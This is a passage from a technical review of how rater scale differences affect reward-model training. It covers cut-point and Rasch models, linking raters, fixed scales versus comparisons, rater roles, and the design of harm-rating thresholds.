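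Behaviour outside the survey can help show whether a correction has removed an artefact. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, adjusted customer satisfaction ratings for how each person used the scale, and found that the adjusted ratings were more closely related to what people bought. *PRISM-X* may allow a similar test for chatbot ratings, because its participants rated each conversation out of 100 and stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. If corrected scores matched these bids better than raw scores did, the correction would look more justified. However, the bids are hypothetical and depend on income.

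### Cut-points for self-chosen classes

PEBS assumes that scores vary almost continuously around a line, which poorly describes a scale with a few classes. On MultiPref, where people graded their preferences on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

A cut-point model treats the grades as ordered classes and estimates the boundaries, or cut-points, that each rater places between them. Suppose one rater uses three classes, with cut-points at quality 3 and 7, and another uses five, with cut-points at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If both give a clip their middle class, the first grade implies a quality between 3 and 7, and the second implies a quality between 4 and 6. The developer can combine the two grades without converting either to the other rater's scale. If the ratings contain random noise, the boundaries become gradual, as in the ordered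 logit model, which can add a new class without moving the old cut-points.

The difficulty is the number of things to estimate. A rater with 12 classes has 11 cut-points, and a class with a single clip says little about where its boundaries lie. Rossi and colleagues use fewer numbers, describing each person's scale use by a location and a spread. If everyone shares one set of cut-points on the rating scale, an offset and a slope are enough to place them on the quality scale:

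rater's cut-point = (shared cut-point − offset) / slope

With shared cut-points of 3 and 7, a rater with an offset of 1 and a slope of 1 moves up a class when quality reaches 2 and again when it reaches 6. Estimating even an offset and a slope for each rater takes a fair amount of data. McCulloch and Rossi warn in their software documentation against using the model when each person has answered only a few questions.

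Shared cut-points also require all raters to use the same classes, but raters who choose their own scales don't. A developer could instead pull each rater's cut-points toward even spacing. The range principle makes even spacing a reasonable first guess, and the rater's grades would outweigh that guess as they accumulated.

A developer can learn the cut-points and the reward model together. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does this for graded comparisons, where the cut-points separate answers such as "slightly better" and "better". It shows that training needs a penalty to keep the solution finite, and reports results at least as good as those of simpler adjustments to the Bradley-Terry model.

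*Item-response models*, which include Rasch models, estimate item quality and rater habits together. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses a version of the Rasch formula that also subtracts the difficulty of the criterion, such as accuracy or coherence, and gives each rater their own thresholds. Self-chosen scales need such thresholds, which can differ between raters in number and spacing. The thresholds can also show that a rater avoids the ends of the scale.

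Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which 15 raters had scored from 1 to 7 for OpenAI. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, from human writers, and from copying an article's first three sentences. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human writers. The researchers attribute the change to the severity of the raters who scored those models.

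There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they evaluated, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by about the same amount, leaving their order mostly unchanged. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately because they could not estimate a joint version, so each fit may have its own zero point, which would make the sources' scores incomparable. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right.

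A class whose upper threshold lies below its lower one is never the most likely answer, whatever the quality. Sachdeva and Boudol found such reversed thresholds when nine AI models rated hateful comments, even on a question about violence on which the models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76). High agreement between raters therefore doesn't prove that every class has a useful meaning. On a self-chosen scale, reversed thresholds would be a reason to merge two neighbouring classes.

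Standard versions of these models don't account for drift in a rater's severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that they assume severity doesn't depend on the order of the items, and proposes an extension.

### Linking raters who share no items

Item-response models can compare two raters only if something connects them. Suppose raters A and B score one set of clips, and raters C and D score a separate set. If we add 2 to the quality of every clip in the second set and 2 to the severity of C and D, every predicted grade stays the same. The second set may therefore have better clips and more severe raters, or worse clips and more lenient raters, and more ratings of the same kind can't settle which.

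One clip that B and C both rate would connect the groups, though a single grade is a noisy link. Connections can also run through a chain of raters, so not everyone has to rate everything. *Judging Plans and Facets* gives an essay-marking example in which the full plan has 1,152 ratings, but 180 well-chosen ones still connect all the essays, examinees and judges, though with less precision. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* warns that such plans can fail because raters who are supposed to change partners may never do so, and recommends checking the connections as soon as the first ratings arrive.

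*Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that if most items get only one rating, it is best to have all raters score the same small set of items, because this gave smaller standard errors than other ways of connecting the raters. The fixed reference items that help detect drift could also serve as this common set.

A common set also makes it easier to add raters later. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the comment scores and question difficulties that human raters had established, and estimated only the severity and thresholds of the AI models they added. A developer could add a new person the same way without changing anyone else's results. Sachdeva and Boudol also aligned two separately fitted scales by shifting one until a single shared survey question had the same difficulty on both. This alignment is accurate only to the extent that the question means the same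 thing to both groups.

When there is no overlap, the analyst has to assume a link between the groups. *Subset connectedness*, part of the guidance for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, suggests adding plausible invented ratings with a weight of 0.01, or setting each group's average to zero. The software will then produce a common scale, but the difference between the groups reflects the analyst's guess.

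PEBS makes an assumption of this kind. Few answers in PRISM were rated by more than one person, so PEBS uses the reward model's predictions to link the raters' scores. This works only if the model measures the same quality for everyone, but a model trained on pooled preferences measures something closer to the majority's taste.

Shared criteria may also help link separate scales. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model compare documents within each web search, which gave a fine-grained ranking but a separate scale for every search. The model also answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. An item-response model used these answers to estimate an offset and a slope for each search. The order within each search stayed the same, but the correlation between a search's average score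 and its average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80.

Researchers could link raters' scales in a similar way by also asking them a few factual questions about each clip, such as whether the robot fell or how many times it hopped. Raters would all have to interpret the questions the same way. Schmidt and colleagues could largely assume this because a single AI model answered all their questions, but two people may well disagree about whether a stumble counts as a fall.

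### When the scales could be anything

All these methods assume something about the shape of the response functions or how they are related. Wang and Shah asked what can be learned from scores without such assumptions. In their basic case, two reviewers each score one of two items, chosen at random. Each reviewer's score rises with quality, but according to an unknown function that an adversary may have chosen. Since neither reviewer has compared the items, the scores seem to give no information about which is better.

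Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule, including picking the item with the higher score, beats a coin toss for every possible pair of response functions. If one reviewer's scores are always above the other's, the higher score only identifies the reviewer. But a rule that uses chance can always do better. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

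and gap is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose items X and Y have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports the true quality, and the other adds 1 to it. If the generous reviewer scores Y, the scores are 0.8 for X and 1.3 for Y. The gap is 0.5, and the rule picks X 33% of the time. If the generous reviewer scores X, the scores are 1.8 for X and 0.3 for Y. The gap is 1.5, and the rule picks X 80% of the time. Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 57% of the time. It does better than chance because it favors the higher score more strongly when the gap is larger, and the gap is larger when the generous reviewer has the better item.

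The same idea extends to ranking many items. If every ranking is equally likely in advance, a rule that uses the scores recovers the true one more often than any rule that uses only each reviewer's ordering. Scores from people with unknown scales therefore contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to a common belief.

However, the advantage can be very small, and the rule can be less accurate than picking the higher score. In a simulation of the two-item case, the rule was right about 55% of the time when one reviewer added 1 to every score. When both reviewers reported the true quality, it was right about 63% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. A developer with good reason to believe that raters differ mainly in their offsets would do better to estimate the offsets.

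The guarantee also requires scores to rise with every increase in quality, but grades with only a few classes can stay the same when quality improves. If both reviewers give everything a 2, the gap is always zero and the rule chooses at random. Letting raters add classes would make ties rarer but wouldn't remove them.

Wang and Shah also assume that each item has one true value that all reviewers perceive. Their reviewers can distort that value in almost any way, but they can't disagree about which item is better. If one rater wants short answers and another wants thorough ones, there is no single correct order for the rule to recover.

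## Whether to fix scales, learn them or ask for comparisons

Before collecting ratings, a developer has to decide whether to give all raters the same scale, to let them use their own scales and then to estimate the differences, or to ask for comparisons instead. The argument for each option depends on assumptions that are true of only some groups of raters.

### The case for a fixed scale

The argument for fixing the scale has two premises:

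1. A developer can pool different people's scores only if each grade means the same to all of them.
2. Labels, rubrics and calibration rounds can give the grades this shared meaning.

A *rubric* describes in writing what earns each grade. In a *calibration round*, raters score the same items, discuss where they differed and often score them again.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how much raters can differ even with a rubric and reference examples. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition. The rubric described every grade, and the experts studied reference paintings that illustrated the grades and could look at them again at any time. Yet the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and 1s and 5s made up between 10% and 81% of their ratings,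 depending on the expert.

Experts in different genres rated different paintings, which may explain part of the spread. But each genre had a mix of good, medium and poor paintings, so this difference probably doesn't explain why one expert used the ends of the scale eight times as often as another. The study had no group without reference paintings, so the references may still have helped.

A defender of fixed scales could reply that the grades were too vague. The top grade for colour in one genre called for "highly personal color use", which is largely a matter of taste. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) gave raters criteria that were easier to check. The raters scored, from 0 to 3, how far reassurance had crowded out useful advice in a chatbot's reply. To do this, they imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence. The reply got a 0 or 1 if what was left was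 still complete, a 2 if it was noticeably thin, and a 3 if almost nothing remained.

Two people recruited online, who had no part in writing this rubric, used it to score 191 replies. Their weighted kappa was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the researchers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. So new people can learn a scale from a rubric, at least when the grades describe something they can check.

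The evidence on calibration rounds is mixed. In *SciEval* (2026), two coders evaluated 29 science lessons with a kappa of only 0.23. When they rescored the same lessons after calibration, kappa rose to 0.72, though they may have remembered what they had agreed. Their kappa of 0.86 on the full set of 221 lessons is better evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a meeting about criteria raised agreement on one yes-or-no question from 65% to 74%. Kappa was still only 0.31, because both annotators answered "yes" at least 69% of the time and would often have agreed by chance.

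Raters can also agree more without judging better. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders decided whether a chatbot had a principled basis for its response or had capitulated. Agreement was too low in a pilot, so the researchers told coders to choose "capitulation" whenever the basis was unclear. Kappa then reached 0.74 for one chatbot and 0.72 for another. Some of that gain comes from unsure coders now giving the same answer. The rule probably also makes capitulation look more common than it is, although the paper treats its figure as a lower bound.

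Checking whether raters move toward an independent standard is more informative. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) did this by comparing seven annotators' ratings with three experts' labels before and after a calibration workshop.

Even if both premises hold, they support fixing the meaning of the grades but not the number of grades. A developer could define grades 0 to 4 in a rubric and still let raters give a −1 or a 5.

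### The case for learning each rater's scale

This argument needs three premises:

1. A rater's scale stays the same while they work.
2. Each rater gives enough ratings for the developer to estimate it.
3. The differences that the correction removes come from how people use the scale, not from what they think of the items.

With a crowd of raters, the weakest assumption is that each person gives enough ratings. In PRISM, the noise in a person's average after six ratings is still nearly as large as the differences between raters that the developer wants to correct. Shrinkage limits the resulting error, but only by treating each person partly as an average rater.

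A few experts can supply plenty of ratings, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, where each expert gave 250. But it is doubtful that the differences between experts reflect only scale use, because they may belong to different schools of taste. Five people are also too few for a good estimate of the average rater, toward whom shrinkage should pull individual estimates.

With a single user, no one else's opinion can be erased, and there are usually enough ratings. The weak assumption is that the user's scale stays the same over time. If the user stretches the scale as a robot improves, a later, better clip can get a lower grade than an earlier one, and no single set of cut-points will fit both grades.

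The usual objection to learning scales is that scores alone can't separate how people use the scale from what they think of the items. Collecting other data from the same people, such as comparisons, partly answers this. If an expert gives paintings low scores but her comparisons match everyone else's, the low scores don't come from a different ranking. She may still sincerely believe that all the paintings are mediocre.

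### The case for comparisons

The case for comparisons also has three premises:

1. People can say which of two outputs is better without sharing a scale.
2. Their answers are at least as consistent as scores.
3. The reward model needs only the order of the outputs and the gaps between them.

Zhao and colleagues tested consistency by having the same experts compare paintings. The experts in each genre judged 612 pairs on every quality. Agreement between their rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

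Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons but got only one rating per expert for each quality, so the rankings from comparisons used much more data. Zhao and colleagues therefore also converted the ratings into choices between the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when the choices came from their ratings. Practice may explain part of this gap, since everyone rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break.

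The comparisons also took much longer, about 108 hours in total versus about 7 for the ratings, so one expert's comparisons took roughly as long as all 15 experts' ratings. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from the full panel's comparisons. For ratings, the equivalent figure was 0.79 with one expert and 0.91 with three. If time is the main constraint, ratings from several people may therefore be a better choice than comparisons from one.

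Comparisons don't remove inconsistency either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between chatbot answers, then chose between the same answers again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

Comparisons still require shared criteria. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), four annotators discussed a practice set and agreed on how to interpret the criteria before they compared data reports. Gan and colleagues credit this discussion with making the judgments more reliable, but they give no measurement from before it. Kendall's W among the annotators was still only 0.51 to 0.65 afterwards.

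### When ratings and rankings disagree

Ratings and comparisons may not measure the same thing. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons of the same answers, with ties allowed. They reported that the ratings and comparisons disagreed about 60% of the time.

| Result | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
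| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other did not | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves a tie, which is unsurprising when two fairly similar answers can both get a 5.

Disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time when scored the same way. The two figures may combine people's answers differently, but changing the format seems to have altered the results about as much as changing the person did.

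Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot, and measured how often people preferred the pick to a stronger model's answer. When people judged by comparing, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model raised it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained one by 5.0. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained on that format. The evidence is much weaker for ratings, where the difference of 0.7 points is negligible.

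These models are now several generations old, but later work also favours comparisons. Zhao and colleagues' results come from the same people judging the same items in both formats. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a reward model for robots correlated with human preferences at 0.55 when it compared two attempts and at 0.42 when it scored each one separately. However, the human labels were also preferences, so comparisons may have done better here too partly because they matched the format of the labels.

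### The level that comparisons leave out

A reward model needs more than the order of outputs and the gaps between their scores when someone has to know whether an output is good enough. Zhao and colleagues' experts compared paintings only within a genre, so their choices can't show whether the landscapes were better than the figure paintings. Their choices also can't show whether a painting deserves a 2 or a 4.

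Ratings supplied the missing level. For each genre and quality, Zhao and colleagues chose three to six paintings on whose grades the experts had largely agreed, and used these as anchors. They estimated each painting's position q from the comparisons, kept the anchors near their rated levels, and converted q to a score:

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

The anchors determine a and b. With a = 1 and b = 0, positions of −1, 0 and 1 become scores of 2.1, 3 and 3.9.

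Two ways of estimating q gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 points without. The result therefore depends less on the choice of formula when anchors are used. This doesn't show that it is more accurate, because methods that share the same anchors should agree more anyway.

The formula also puts a ceiling back on the scores. Positions of 5 and 6 become 4.97 and 4.99, so two outstanding paintings get nearly the same score even if experts clearly prefer one. A developer who wants a scale with no limit at either end can keep q itself.

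Another way to recover the level is to let people reject an answer outright. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats rejection as an "outside option" and defines the reward as

reward = log(probability of choosing the answer / probability of choosing the outside option)

An answer that people accept 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and one they accept 27% of the time has a reward of −1. A positive reward therefore means that people accept the answer more than half the time, whereas the sign has no meaning under the Bradley-Terry model.

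Scores can help even a developer who trains only on comparisons, because they show whether both answers in a pair are good or both are poor, which a comparison alone does not. According to *AIR* (2025), pairs of good answers, such as a 9 and a 7, are better training data than pairs of poor answers with the same gap, such as a 3 and a 1. Chatbots trained on the high-scoring pairs did 9.35 points better overall.

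### When a rater's scale is part of the answer

Correcting a rater's scale treats the rater's way of using it as an error. Whether that is right depends on why the developer asked this person. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, raters help the designers learn something, such as a fact or a community's opinion. Under *authority*, raters have the standing to decide because they represent the public.

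The table applies these roles to a rater who scores everything lower than other people do.

| Role | Coyne's example | What the low scores may be |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The chatbot's tone | An error, if the designers would have scored higher |
| Evidence about a fact | The right dose of a medicine | An error, unless the rater knows something others don't |
| Evidence about a community | Whether lyrics are offensive | Part of the opinion the developer wants to measure |
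| Authority | Whether to take a stance on a disputed election | Part of the decision, if the rater means a stricter standard |

Even when a rater's standard should influence the result, the size of their scores may not be a good guide. Suppose two people give answer A a 5 and answer B a 1, while three others give A a 3 and B a 4. A wins on average, 3.8 to 2.8, although three of the five people prefer B. The developer might accept this result if the first two feel more strongly, but if they just use the ends of the scale more, as some of the painting experts did, they have gained influence by accident. Majority rule, which Coyne notes is the usual default for settling such disagreements, ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

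Under extension, a calibration round succeeds if it brings raters into line with the designers, but under authority this defeats the purpose. Coyne argues that selecting raters who agree with the designers, training them on worked examples and overruling them all suppress the independence on which their authority depends. High agreement also doesn't indicate quality when the aim is to learn how opinions vary.

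A developer may be able to give such raters a common unit by defining grades in terms of consequences, though this method is untested. The top grade for harm could mean "the system should never produce this", which resembles a question that Coyne suggests for raters with authority. People would still disagree about which answers deserve the grade, but they would mean the same thing by it.

Someone training their own robot is both designer and rater. Their scale can't be judged wrong by anyone else's standard, so the only error to look for is inconsistency.

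### Combining the methods

The three approaches are compatible, and a developer can take parts from each. Researchers have tested some of these parts more thoroughly than others.

| Part | Purpose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference items, with room to score beyond them | A common unit without a floor or ceiling | Agreement usually rose in Santhanam and colleagues' study; accuracy is unknown |
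| Repeat items | Detecting drift | Researchers use them to measure consistency, but apparently not yet to correct a reward model |
| A stored identity for each rater | Estimating individual scales | PEBS predicted scores better but ranked answers no better |
| A stored time for each rating | Modelling drift | Untested as a correction |
| Comparisons anchored by ratings | Reliable order plus a level | Zhao and colleagues tested this with experts and with an AI judge |

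Some items can serve as both a reference and a check. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, and a few pairs were identical. Identical pairs should get the top score of 5, and they did in 46 of 48 judgments. When annotators rated ordinary pairs again after a long gap, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

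Comparing new items with a few reference items takes far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. Zhao and colleagues had an AI model compare 50 paintings with one another, then place each of nearly 3,000 others by comparing it with ten of those 50. This took about 31,000 comparisons instead of 4.5 million. A scoring model trained on the results had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' combined scores, compared with 0.63 when trained on majority votes between pairs and 0.56 when trained on the AI model's direct scores. The experts' combined scores came from a similar procedure, which could favour this method, but it also did best against the experts' plain average ratings.

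### One user training a robot

A single user could start with a few rating classes and add more at either end. White and colleagues suggest that people can more easily give each class a clear meaning when there are not too many. The developer could keep one typical clip from each class on screen for reference.

With seven reference clips ranked from worst to best, a user can place a new clip in three comparisons. The user compares it with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the remaining half, then with the one clip left. A new clip that beats the best reference may need a new class. Comparing clips this way should make it harder to stretch the scale without noticing, because the user sees the old references next to the new clip.

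The developer should also record when each class appeared and mix old clips into later batches. If the user gives an old clip a different grade, the developer can ask them to compare it directly with a new clip to see how they now rank the two.

Kharyal and colleagues have tested extendable scales with people, but not while the robot was still learning. The reference clips, the repeats and the three-comparison procedure still need to be tested with people while the robot is learning.

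### A crowd giving few ratings each

People who give only a few ratings each have little time to develop a scale, and the developer has little chance of learning it. For them, a fixed scale with checkable grades is better than a self-chosen one. Comparisons also work well when all the outputs answer the same prompt and nobody needs to know how good each one is.

Several people should judge each item. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how reliable people's preference ratings were for the same content as text and as audio. The reliability of one rater was only 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard formula for the average of k raters is

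reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. For text, four raters give 0.56 and ten give 0.76. The paper recommends three or four raters per item for moderate reliability, and estimates that good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rating. Averaging is appropriate when the raters are estimating the same thing, but it would hide a real split in opinion.

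A small set of items that everyone rates would let the developer compare raters, but it uses up scarce ratings. If five of each person's ten ratings are for common items, half the ratings go to calibration. Simulations support using common items to link raters, and Ariel and Laban's results support checkable rubrics. No one has tested which of the two improves a reward model more for the same money.

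### Harm ratings with a threshold

Comparisons alone are a poor fit for harm ratings, because a developer has to know which answers are unacceptable. If two answers have rewards of −3 and −1 relative to an outside option, people would accept them 5% and 27% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would correctly predict that 88% of people prefer the second answer, but that prediction would not show that most people reject both.

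A better design would define the threshold in a rubric and illustrate it with reference answers just above and just below it. Raters could then grade severity, and could add grades if an answer was unusually harmful. Letting them do this carries little risk, because new grades at the top would not move the threshold.

The developer could also check whether each rater's scores are informative at the threshold. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) separates how people use a scale from how they respond to severity. It examines whether a rater's scores tend to rise with severity and whether they distinguish violations above a given level from those below it. A rater who uses only the two ends of the scale might therefore still be useful.

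The raters' role determines who should set the threshold. If the threshold expresses company policy, calibrating against the designers' labels is appropriate. If it should reflect what the public will tolerate, the developer needs a representative group and should not train away the group's disagreements.

Raters may change what they count as harmful even when they have reference answers. In a study by Levari and colleagues, people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. Raters may likewise call more borderline answers harmful as harmful answers become rare, and their answers to an accept-or-reject question could shift in the same way. To test whether reference answers prevent this, researchers could make harmful answers rarer for two groups of raters, show only one group the reference answers, and compare how often each group flags the same borderline cases.
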